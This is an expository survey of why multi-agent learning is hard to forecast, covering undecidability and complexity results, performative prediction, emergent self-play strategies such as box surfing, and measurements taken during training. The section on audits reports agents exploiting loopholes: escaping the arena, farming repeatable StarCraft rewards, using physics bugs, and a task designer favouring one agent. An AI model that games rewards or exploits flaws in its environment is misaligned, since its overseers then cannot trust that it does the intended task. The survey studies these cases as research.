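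The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. If a program H always gave the right answer, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's output is that D will stop, and it stops if H's output is that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*. People can still work out whether many individual programs stop.

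### A game that works like a computer

Applying this to learning first requires a system that changes smoothly and still imitates a Turing machine. *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) explains Cristopher Moore's 1991 idea of storing the tape in the digits of two numbers. If the current cell and the cells to its right contain 3, 1 and 4, the first number is 0.314. Moving one cell to the right then means multiplying by ten and passing the 3 to the second number, which stores the left side of the tape. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square, and each step of the program moves that point.

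In 2021, the same three mathematicians found a continuous flow on a 17-dimensional sphere that simulates a universal Turing machine and is defined by polynomial equations of degree 58. Each input is assigned its own starting point on the sphere, and each possible output is assigned its own region. The path from an input's starting point enters an output's region if and only if the program stops with that output.

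Andrade and colleagues turned this flow into a game. The replicator equation looks too simple for the job, because with a fixed payoff table the payoff of each action depends only linearly on the policy, while the polynomials contain products of up to 58 factors. The solution is to give every product a variable of its own. For example, let a positive quantity $z$ change according to $\dot z = z(1-z^2)$, so that it settles at 1. If $u = z^2$, then

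$$\dot u = 2z\dot z = 2u(1-u)$$

and the growth rate of $u$, which is $2(1-u)$, no longer contains a square. Now let $x$ be the probability of the first of two actions, and set $u = x/(1-x)$. Apart from a change in speed, the equation becomes

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2-4x)$$

This is the replicator equation for a game in which two players earn 2 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. When $z$ settles at 1, $x$ settles at one half.

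In the full construction, Andrade and colleagues use a term like $z(1-z^2)$ to pull every path onto the sphere, and shift the coordinates to keep them all positive. Each product then becomes an action. There are $\binom{76}{18}$ products of up to 58 factors drawn from 18 variables, so the game needs at most about $1.25 \times 10^{17}$ actions.

No procedure can always tell, from the payoff table, the starting policy and a target set, whether learning will ever reach the target. Applied to this game, such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If learning does reach the target, a sufficiently accurate simulation will eventually show it, but until then there is no general way to find out whether it ever will.

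The replicator equation is a *no-regret* rule, which means that in the long run a player's average payoff is at least what the best single action in hindsight would have earned. A forecaster can rely on this guarantee in the constructed game even when they cannot predict which strategies the players will use.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, since convergence is a special case of reaching a set. This inference needs more support, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the target sets in their proof represent the outputs of programs, not equilibria.

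The proof also assumes that learning happens in continuous time. Real algorithms take separate steps, and the known bound on the gap between multiplicative weights and the replicator equation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Andrade and colleagues therefore proved a weaker result for multiplicative weights. For any fixed limit on running time, it can imitate every program that finishes within the limit, provided its learning steps are small enough. Running a program up to the limit shows whether it finishes in time, so this result doesn't make anything undecidable. Whether multiplicative weights can imitate programs with no limit on running time is an open question.

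### Games whose equilibria no learning rule fully captures

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that no learning rule in a large class leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Replacing the replicator equation with another rule from this class would therefore not let forecasters rely on computing the equilibria alone. The class contains every rule that is deterministic, memoryless (the current strategies alone determine the next ones) and continuous (strategies change without jumps). The rule need not be sensible in any other way, and players may even use information about each other's payoffs.

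Their example is a game with two players and three actions each. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles swapped.

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

All three actions give the same payoff against an opponent who plays action 2. Because of such ties, the game has infinitely many equilibria, which form a six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies.

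The proof uses the shape of this loop. If the points on a round table drift smoothly towards the rim, at least one must stay behind, because a disc cannot be deformed onto its rim without tearing. The space of strategies has no hole but the loop of equilibria does, so the whole space cannot flow onto the loop either. Under any rule of this kind, some players will cycle, settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium after coming close to it.

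The result also holds for approximate equilibria, where players may be up to about 0.09 short of their best payoff, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For smaller tolerances, such as 0.03, it also covers games with slightly different payoffs, so it doesn't depend on exact ties.

However, the theorem does not apply directly to most reinforcement learning agents, because they explore at random and many store past experience, which its assumptions exclude. Milionis and colleagues point out that some learning rules with random steps do reach approximate equilibria almost certainly.

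### Rules that converge but are hard to compute

The theorem requires a rule to treat the whole loop of equilibria as a single destination that attracts everything around it. Without this requirement, some deterministic rules do reach a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that if players only have to end up at some equilibrium, a trivial rule works in every game by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving players straight towards it. They also describe a more complicated rule for *non-degenerate* games, which lack the coincidental ties of the example and include almost all games. This rule divides the space of strategies into regions around the different equilibria and steers players towards a nearby one, with adjustments at the borders to avoid jumps.

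Neither rule is a realistic model of learning, because players would have to know the equilibria before they started. Biggar and colleagues ask whether a rule could always reach an equilibrium through steps that are each easy to compute, meaning that the computing time per step grows no faster than some power of the size of the game.

The steps of the walk-straight rule almost certainly cannot be computed efficiently. A single step gives a direction, and an equilibrium must lie somewhere along that line. Biggar and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the equilibria on a given line, so if a step were easy to compute, an equilibrium would be easy to find in any game. Finding an equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, so an efficient method for it would solve every problem in that class efficiently. Computer scientists write this as P = PPAD and generally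 think it is false.

They use a similar argument for the rule with slices. If a game has only one equilibrium, players head straight for it from every point. If it has several, the adjustments at the borders bend the paths, and the direction of movement at a random point almost never points exactly at an equilibrium. Checking the direction at one random point would therefore almost always reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so if the rule's steps were easy to compute, NP would equal RP, meaning that fast algorithms using random choices could solve every problem in NP.

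Their most general theorem concerns rules that have a measure of progress, a quantity that always moves in the same direction until the players reach equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure were easy to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class, CLS, which is also thought unlikely. The question remains open for rules without such a measure. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule with easily computed steps always reached an equilibrium, P would equal PPAD. This is hard to prove because such a rule might take too many steps, so it wouldn't immediately give a fast way to find equilibria. They also show that the method behind the two results above, which treats the rule as a black box and learns from a limited number of its steps, is unlikely to prove the conjecture.

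The end point of a particular learning rule may still be easy to predict. Biggar and colleagues suggest that forecasters should work out where the replicator equation leads instead of assuming a Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that one can efficiently compute its *attractors*, the sets towards which paths tend, and even which attractor a given starting point leads to. The undecidability result doesn't refute this conjecture, since one might know which attractor a path approaches without knowing whether the path ever enters some smaller region.

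### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also fail because people react to it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the share of drivers who will use a road. Drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy, so the actual share is always 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 80% is then wrong, because only 20% of drivers use the road, but a forecast of 50% is correct. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that under suitable conditions there is always a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. In the simplest case, this is because a continuous curve of outcomes against forecasts has to cross the line on which the two are equal.

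In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when the reaction to them is not continuous. His method produces *calibrated* forecasts, meaning events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It sometimes has to choose between forecasts at random.

Calibration is a weak requirement. For example, a forecast of 100% might make an event certain, while a forecast of 50% gives it even odds. Both forecasts would be calibrated, but the second would predict the outcome no better than a coin toss. Perdomo proved that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, in a setting where other forecasts would do much better.

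Research on *performative prediction* studies learners whose predictions change the data they learn from. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) consider several learners that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds predicting a price. Each prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, in proportion to the learner's influence (for a fund, its capital). After every round, the learners adjust their models with a form of multiplicative weights. Under some technical conditions, they reach a stable point if their learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, chaos appears once their total influence is large enough.

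In the simplest case, where each model has two weights and all the learners start out the same, the equation is identical to the one for drivers choosing between two roads. In the simulated example of Piliouras and Yu, the stable point is $b = 0.7$ and the reaction strength is $a = 20\eta(1+L)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The threshold $2/(b(1-b))$ is about 9.5, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the learners should settle if $L$ is below about 8.5. Eight learners with an influence of 1 each would settle. At $L = 14$ the simulation behaved chaotically, even when the learners could only estimate the correction from small samples.

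The theorem is a little weaker than the word "chaos" suggests. It guarantees infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again, but these points may be so rare that a random choice would almost never pick one. The long-run average is still predictable, as it was for the drivers. In this case, the average weight is 0.7.

Total influence is a crude measure because it ignores who affects whom. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies learners that all retrain at the same time on data produced by their previous models. It represents their influences as a matrix $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma_{ij}$ limits how far a change in learner $j$'s model can move learner $i$'s best model. The convergence guarantee depends on the matrix's *spectral radius*, the factor by which a disturbance grows per round in the long run. If it is below 1, the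 learners converge to a single stable point from any start. For two learners that affect only each other, the spectral radius is $\sqrt{\Gamma_{12}\Gamma_{21}}$. Influences of 4 and 0.2 give about 0.89, so the pair converges even though one influence is very strong. Raising the weaker influence to 0.3 gives about 1.10, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems above the threshold in which every learner with only local information keeps accumulating losses, but their proof covers only a limited period that gets shorter as the spectral radius rises. Other systems above the threshold may settle. The guarantee below the threshold assumes that each learner's problem has a single, sharply defined best solution, which is generally not true of neural networks. Computing a stable point can also be hard in the worst case. For a single learner, *On the Computational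 Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding an approximately stable point becomes PPAD-hard just above the corresponding threshold.

In a closed simulation, the agents never see the researcher's forecast, so they cannot react to it. The problem arises when the forecast influences the people who deploy the agents, or when the agents learn from markets and users that respond to their predictions.

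### How far the limits reach

The game of Andrade and colleagues is too large to write down, because with $10^{17}$ actions its payoff table would have more than $10^{34}$ entries. They expect that much smaller games would suffice, but nobody knows how small. The game is also highly artificial, because its payoffs are built to simulate a computer and its starting policy has to encode a program. A longer program needs more digits, so the players' probabilities have to be correct to more decimal places.

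Noise would destroy those digits. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied systems that stay within a bounded region and receive a small random push at every step. They proved that for almost every size of push, an algorithm can compute how often the system visits each region in the long run, even if this is uncomputable without noise. Learning agents that explore at random seem closer to this case than to the exact equations. But the result does not cover the path of a single run, and the computing time depends on the system and the size of the noise, so the computation may be impractical for agents with thousands of parameters.

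A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how common the bad cases are. Extremely simple systems can be among them. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs noise-free systems with one variable and a quadratic rule for which no algorithm can find the long-run statistics. It leaves open how often such systems occur in practice.

*Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2024) studies many agents who each choose between two actions and whose influences on one another's rewards are set at random. When most influences are mutual, learning can settle at any of a huge number of equilibria, with an average reward that is fairly high but clearly below the best possible. Garnier-Brun and colleagues consider it impossible to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, or who will do better than average, because both depend so sensitively on the starting point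 and the exact influences. This unpredictability is probably a more realistic concern for MARL than undecidability, because it can arise without a specially built game.

Undecidability rules out a universal predictor, a single program that gives the right answer for every game, starting policy and target. Predictors for narrower classes of games remain possible. In a *potential game*, for example, one function of everyone's strategies goes up whenever a player gains by changing their own strategy. The replicator equation always moves uphill on this function, so it cannot cycle. Biggar and colleagues also mention proofs that some learning rules converge in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games where one player has only two actions. Even in these classes, the size of the learning steps matters. Choosing between two roads is a potential game, but drivers who react too strongly still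 behave chaotically.

The other way around undecidability is to limit the time. Even if it may be undecidable whether learning will *ever* reach a set, one can find out whether it will do so within a million updates by simulating them. The simulation may take a long time, however, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine whether a program stops within a given number of steps much faster than by running it. This limit would largely apply to a game that imitates arbitrary programs, so a forecaster might have no better option than to carry out the whole run, as with Bedau's patterns in the Game of Life.

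## Self-play experiments and strategies their designers did not expect

For most games, nobody can calculate what agents will learn, so researchers train them and watch what they do. The best-known surprise came from a simple game of hide-and-seek. The researchers later described what they had expected, so readers can compare that with the results.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab an object in front of them, and lock it in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

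Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move during the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the opposite. Agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside the play area. No agent earned points for using boxes or ramps.

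The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
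| 5 | Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. All the figures are approximate. In a separate timing experiment, for example, the standard setup took 132 million games to reach the fourth stage.

Each new strategy made the other team's old one less effective and gave that team something new to learn. Joel Leibo and other researchers at DeepMind call this an *autocurriculum*, a series of tasks that the agents set each other without a human teacher. Non-stationarity is useful here because each agent has a reason to keep learning as the others change.

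The fifth strategy, which the researchers called box surfing, is possible because the simulator lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are off the ground. A seeker drags a box to one of the ramps that the hiders have locked at the edge of the arena, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. When the seeker then pushes itself forward, the box moves along underneath. Seekers need a ramp because the boxes are too high to climb without one, and they can still climb a locked ramp even though they can't move it.

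### What the researchers had expected

Baker and colleagues had believed that ramp defence would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the team, but box surfing did. OpenAI also wrote of strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". The team therefore seems to have expected the first four strategies but not the last two, although these accounts are weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance.

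A second game is a clearer test, because Baker and colleagues designed it to produce a particular strategy. They scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of an arena. Seekers earned points by collecting the food, and hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. This was arguably better, since a small trap for two seekers protected all the food.

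This strategy proved quite stable when the researchers varied a penalty used in training. They had originally penalised hiders for going too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in about half the training time, and when it applied throughout the game, they took about twice as long.

Other small changes did alter the strategy. In one version of hide-and-seek, hiders could also eat food, and each piece they ate was replaced by another elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a sixth or a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to build a fort large enough to enclose it. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A forecaster who had seen only the results for the two smaller squares would probably have predicted an even larger fort.

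### What a smaller experiment would have missed

After the hiders learned to defend against ramps, about 270 million games passed before box surfing appeared, more than twice as many as the first four stages had taken together. A team that stopped training after 300 million games could reasonably have concluded that the agents would find no new strategies.

The amount of experience used for each update also mattered. The standard batch contained 64,000 short sequences of ten steps each. With half as many, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach ramp defence. With 16,000 or 8,000, Baker and colleagues report that training never converged. OpenAI more cautiously reports that these runs did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of games. They might have reached it later, but a group using a quarter of the standard batch size and the same limit on games would have seen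 neither ramp defence nor box surfing. Researchers could not have predicted this from the small effect of halving the batch.

Variety in the training games also affected how many stages the agents reached. With random walls, they reached all six even if each team had only one member and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, they reached four when team size, boxes and starting positions still varied, but only two when each team had one member. In some of these simpler settings, hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields. Here, a simplified game, which researchers often use to make experiments cheaper, could have given a misleading picture of the full one.

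The agents' skills also poorly predicted what they would do under another reward. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks and let them continue learning. On three tasks, they did slightly better than both agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously learned to explore. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused.

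### Soccer and sumo

Passing in soccer is much less surprising than box surfing, but it also appeared late. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained a population of 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. The agents earned rewards for scoring, running towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal, and lost points for conceding. Passing earned no reward. During training, modified copies of stronger agents replaced weaker ones, and this process also adjusted how much each reward counted.

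At first, the players all chased the ball, but later they spread out and made long passes. To measure the change, Liu and colleagues gave one player the ball, put two opponents in front of that player, and placed a teammate to the left or right. After 5 billion training steps, the players completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56.

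Anyone who knows soccer could have guessed that good players would pass, but the timing would have been much harder to predict. Someone who studied the agents after 5 billion steps might have concluded that they tended to play alone. Counting all passes would also have missed the change, because the total in normal matches stayed about the same throughout training and only passes longer than 10 metres became much more common.

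Results between trained teams were not easy to predict either. For one pair of teams, Elo ratings, which summarise results against many opponents, predicted that the higher-rated team would win 62% of their matches, but the lower-rated team won or drew 59.7%.

In simulated sumo, tactics differed from run to run. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained humanoid and four-legged wrestlers to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. The winner gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw, both lost 1,000. To get learning started, the researchers also rewarded wrestlers for simple skills such as standing up, but phased these rewards out early in training.

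In one run, the humanoids learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another, one wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Bansal and colleagues report that different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. When they kept the early rewards throughout training, the wrestlers just stood up and moved towards the centre. This would have been fairly easy to predict from the rewards, but the rules of sumo did not indicate which fighting tactic a particular run would produce.

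Some of what the wrestlers learned was useful outside sumo. Bansal and colleagues exposed a sumo-trained humanoid to simulated wind. In the weakest wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the difference was much smaller, at 123 steps against 95. Balance seems to be less specific to one game than the building skills of the hide-and-seek agents.

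### How often the same strategy returns

The main hide-and-seek results come from three training runs, which is too few to establish how common a strategy is. Even if a strategy appears in all three, the 95% lower confidence bound on its frequency is only 37%, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$.

Kanitscheider, who had worked on the original study, later tested this with Edwards in *AutoDIME* (2022). They used a simpler version of the game with one room in a corner, but enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres, which made useful tricks harder to discover by accident. They trained at least eight seeds for each method. With random starting positions, all the runs soon reached fort building, but only 60% reached ramp use and 25% ramp defence. They then added a second learner, a "teacher", which chose where the boxes and ramp started and earned rewards when the agents' estimates of their future points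 were wrong. With this teacher, every run reached ramp use and ramp defence.

The order in which strategies appear seems to be more repeatable than whether they appear at all. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) trained agents on the corner-room game with a different method and also found four stages, with fort building second and ramp use third. This order makes sense because seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a fort to climb into. A forecaster might therefore predict which strategy would come next without knowing whether a given run will reach it.

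In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained four defenders, which could only move sideways, against an attacker that designed enemy units and sent them down the board. Hill identified four tactics that nobody had programmed. After 500 training games, the attacker placed a tough unit in front of a more dangerous one in 98.2% of games and attacked on both sides in 94.0%. The defenders spread out in 92.6% and concentrated their fire in 81.4%. These are averages over 100 runs, so the agents in a few runs may never have learned some of the tactics.

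Hill's experiment also tested whether an autocurriculum was necessary. When one side trained against an opponent that acted at random and never learned, the four rates fell to between 9.3% and 21.2%. For the attacker, shorter games may explain part of the drop, since they lasted 14 steps on average instead of 83. But the defenders' games were longer than before, and they still rarely cooperated. A learning opponent isn't always necessary for unplanned strategies, though. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave teams of agents only a goal to reach, and the teams tried various ways of coordinating as they learned.

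Cooperative games often have several equally good solutions, and the random seed can determine which one the agents adopt. *PopGen* (2026) trained five groups of four policies, each policy with its own seed, on a game in which agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. In one group, the policies settled on four different landmarks, and in another all four chose the western one. Four policies choosing at random would cover all the landmarks only 9% of the time, so the results fit random choice fairly well, although *PopGen* treats them as evidence that self-play tends to collapse to a few conventions. One could have predicted that the agents would learn to meet, but not which landmark they would choose.

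Common conventions can still be highly repeatable. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) compared five self-play seeds in a cooperative card game with hints. The most common conventions were almost equally strong in all five. The large differences were in situations that made up less than 1% of plays, where the strength of one convention ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points. A forecast based on a few seeds would therefore predict ordinary play well but rare situations poorly.

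Overall performance can also be more consistent than individual behaviour. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a competitive game in which agents trained against a mix of opponents, the cumulative win rate rose steadily in all ten seeds. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton, found that training against a broader range of past opponents delayed the point at which progress seemed to stop. Individual seeds varied, but the delay was clear when the study compared all five.

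Published examples probably make surprising strategies look more common than they are. If eight groups had each trained one run of the enlarged corner-room game without a teacher, about two would have seen ramp defence, and those two would have had more interesting results to publish. This problem is greater for collections of anecdotes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly and conclude that such behaviour is commonplace. The cases show that it happens in many areas of AI, but they were chosen because they were surprising. Estimating how often it happens would also require counting the runs in which the agents behaved roughly as expected.

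### Could an audit have revealed box surfing?

The rule that made box surfing possible was in the simulator before training began. Someone who had checked what happens when an agent stands on a box, grabs it and moves could have discovered the trick in a few minutes. This complicates one interpretation of box surfing, which is that nobody can predict what kinds of strategies an arms race between learning agents will produce, because each strategy changes which ones will work next.

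Many other surprises had causes that a careful audit might have found. Dharna and colleagues report that the first hide-and-seek arena had no boundary, so hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever. In a combat task based on the video game StarCraft II, agents earned points for damaging enemy shields, so some learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. Others left the area where the program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI fought the battle for them. An auditor could have looked for rewards that agents can collect repeatedly and for places where the rules stop applying.

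Some unplanned strategies don't depend on a flaw in the simulator. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded simulated drones mainly for passing gates and for doing so before their opponent. The drones learned to overtake and block, although neither earned a separate reward. The policies also worked on real drones without further training, which would have been unlikely if they had relied on impossible physics. Designers could have anticipated both tactics by listing what human racers do, but not by auditing the simulator.

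General knowledge of objects would also have been enough to suggest forts and ramps. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated hide-and-seek in a one-against-one version, with agents based on a pretrained AI model. The agents wrote short programs to control their movements and kept notes between rounds of five games. In the one recorded run, hiders were building shelters by round 4 and seekers were using ramps by round 10. The model may have read about the OpenAI experiment in training, so this is not a clean test of whether it could have invented the strategies. Still, the result is consistent with the OpenAI team's experience that these stages were the easier ones to foresee.

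Game theory can also suggest strategies to look for. Dharna and colleagues describe learning agents that took their opponents' learning into account and discovered *tit-for-tat* in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating at first and defecting only after the other player had defected. This surprised the researchers, but game theorists had known the strategy for decades, and a list of known strategies for the game would have included it.

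Still, the hide-and-seek team missed box surfing even though they had already fixed the problem of hiders running away and knew that agents exploit loopholes. Some flaws are also hard to find by reading the rules. For example, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the arena. This exploited an error in how the simulator calculates contact between objects, which an auditor could probably have found only by experiment.

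Other problems come from the agents' incentives. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a training method in which one agent learns to design tasks for two others and is rewarded when the first does better than the second. In an experiment with a simulated robot, the designer seemed to make the task easy for the first agent and hard for the second. An auditor could have seen from the rewards that the designer had an incentive to favour the first agent, but it would have been harder to predict that the designer could tell the two apart. The researchers never fully worked out how it did so.

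Even a complete list of loopholes would not predict what agents will learn. Box surfing became worthwhile only after hiders began building forts and locking ramps, and it took hundreds of millions of games to appear. An audit could have shown that it was possible, but probably not when it would emerge or whether it would do so in most runs. The list would also include many tricks that agents never discover or have no reason to use. Testing how well audits work would require people to list and rank possible exploits before training, then compare the list with what the agents do over many seeds. None of the self-play studies described here did this.

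## Measurements taken during training

A training program records many measurements while agents learn, such as their rewards, the errors in their estimates and the size of each change to their neural networks. If some of these changed before the agents' behaviour did, they could help a forecaster predict when a new strategy will appear, which an audit of the simulator can't reveal. So far, researchers have mostly used such measurements to describe runs that had already finished.

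### The temporal-difference error

In the Q-learning formula, the quantity in square brackets, $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$, is the *temporal-difference error* (TD error). It is the agent's estimate of the action's value after seeing the reward and the next state, minus its estimate before acting. Suppose a predator estimates that moving left is worth 10. It moves left, loses 5 points and arrives in a square where its best action has an estimated value of 18. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $-5 + 0.9 \times 18 - 10 = 1.2$, so the original estimate was a little too low.

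If nothing random happens and all the estimates are correct, every TD error is zero. When the other agents change their policies, some estimates become too high and others too low, so the errors spread out on both sides of zero even if their average hardly changes. For this reason, *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) uses the variance of the TD error within an episode as a proxy for drift, which is change over time in $P_i$, the transition probabilities that agent $i$ experiences.

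The variance is an imperfect substitute because chance also makes the errors vary. In the fork game, an episode ends after one move, so the TD error is the reward (1 or 0) minus the estimate. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a catch. When the prey switched from going left 50% of the time to 20%, the variance for a predator going left fell from 0.25 to 0.16, even though the prey's behaviour had changed a lot. The average error would have been a better sign of the change, since it dropped from 0 to −0.3.

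### A map of coordination on grids

Yamaguchi trained agents to reach a single goal on square grids with sides of 8, 16, 24 and 32 cells. There was one agent for every 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 cells, so the groups ranged from 2 agents to 288. Each agent lost 0.005 points per step and gained 1 point at the goal. All the agents in a group shared one neural network, which also received a label identifying the agent it was controlling. Yamaguchi left out the most crowded version of the largest grid because it needed too much computation, and ran training with 50 random seeds for each of the other 19 combinations of size and density.

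The results form a map based on two measures. One is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The other is a stability index,

$$S = 1 - \frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the TD error for one combination and $v_{\max}$ is the highest variance for any of them. Yamaguchi distinguishes three regimes. In the *coordinated* regime, on small and sparsely populated grids, agents reliably learned to reach the goal. In the *fragile* regime, coordination came and went. For example, 18 agents on the grid of side 24 repeatedly started arriving together and then stopped doing so, whereas 16 agents on the grid of side 16 quickly learned to coordinate. In the *jammed* regime, on larger or more crowded grids, the whole group almost never reached the goal.

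Yamaguchi writes that the growth of drift predicts when the fragile and jammed regimes begin. However, the map uses data from the last quarter of training, when the outcome was already visible, and Yamaguchi did not test any boundary on a new grid size, a new density or held-out seeds.

The boundaries also depend heavily on how Yamaguchi drew them. The thresholds for a high success rate and a high stability index are the 60th percentiles of the same 19 values, so at most eight combinations can exceed each one, even if the agents coordinate almost perfectly everywhere. Yamaguchi then measured how far each combination lay from the point where both measures equal their thresholds, and drew the boundary at a distance of 0.4. This produced two lines, with the fragile regime between them. But distance is lowest near that point and rises on either side, so the method could produce two lines even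 if coordination declined smoothly.

The success rate is also a stricter test for larger groups. If each agent independently reached the goal 99% of the time, a pair would succeed in 98% of episodes, but a group of 256 would succeed in only about 8%. This effect could explain some of the apparent collapse of coordination.

It is also unclear what low variance means. The main text associates small, sparse grids with stability, but an appendix reports that variance was larger on small grids and stayed low and almost flat on large ones, especially where the agents jammed. Yamaguchi attributes this to weaker drift in jammed groups, where noise in the network's updates dominates. If so, low variance can accompany either success or complete failure, and an alarm based on variance alone would miss the jams.

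In a further experiment, Yamaguchi removed the labels the network used to identify which agent it was controlling. The three regimes disappeared. The variance stayed low, the success rate no longer depended on density, and the agents did not learn to coordinate. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift, which in turn causes the regimes. The experiment used 25 seeds and only the two smaller grids, so it did not include the fragile group of 18 agents.

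The meaning of drift also changes during the argument. At first it means that $P_i$ changes over time, but in the experiment without labels it means that $P_i$ differs from one agent to another. Agents with the same $P_i$ still change the problem for each other whenever their shared network changes. A simpler explanation for the result is that agents without labels have fewer ways to take on different roles, because the network treats any two agents with the same observation alike.

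Yamaguchi's data would allow a real test of prediction. One could draw the boundaries using the three smaller grids and predict the regimes on the largest, or use the first quarter of training in 40 seeds to find a rule that predicts the final success rate, then test it on the other ten.

### Training runs as noisy dynamical systems

Rudd-Jones and colleagues measure how the agents' parameters move during training. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published a revised version, *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in a journal in 2026. They write each agent's learning as

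$$\theta^i_{h+1} = g^i(\theta^i_h, s_h, a^i_h) + \nu_h$$

Here $\theta^i_h$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$ after update $h$, and $g^i$ is its learning rule. The symbols $s_h$ and $a^i_h$ stand for the states visited and the agent's actions since the last update, and $\nu_h$ collects all the randomness from exploration, the environment and the updates themselves. The equations for different agents are coupled because the states depend on every agent's actions. Unlike the replicator equation, this description includes the noise, but it generally has no closed-form solution, so the researchers study recorded runs.

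The early part of each run is discarded before the rest is analysed. The *long-run distribution* gives the share of time that the parameters spend in each region. If they stay in one small region, learning has more or less settled. A blurred ring in the distribution suggests a noisy cycle. A *recurrence plot* has time on both axes and a dot wherever the parameters were nearly the same at both times. A regular cycle produces evenly spaced diagonal lines, and pure noise produces scattered dots.

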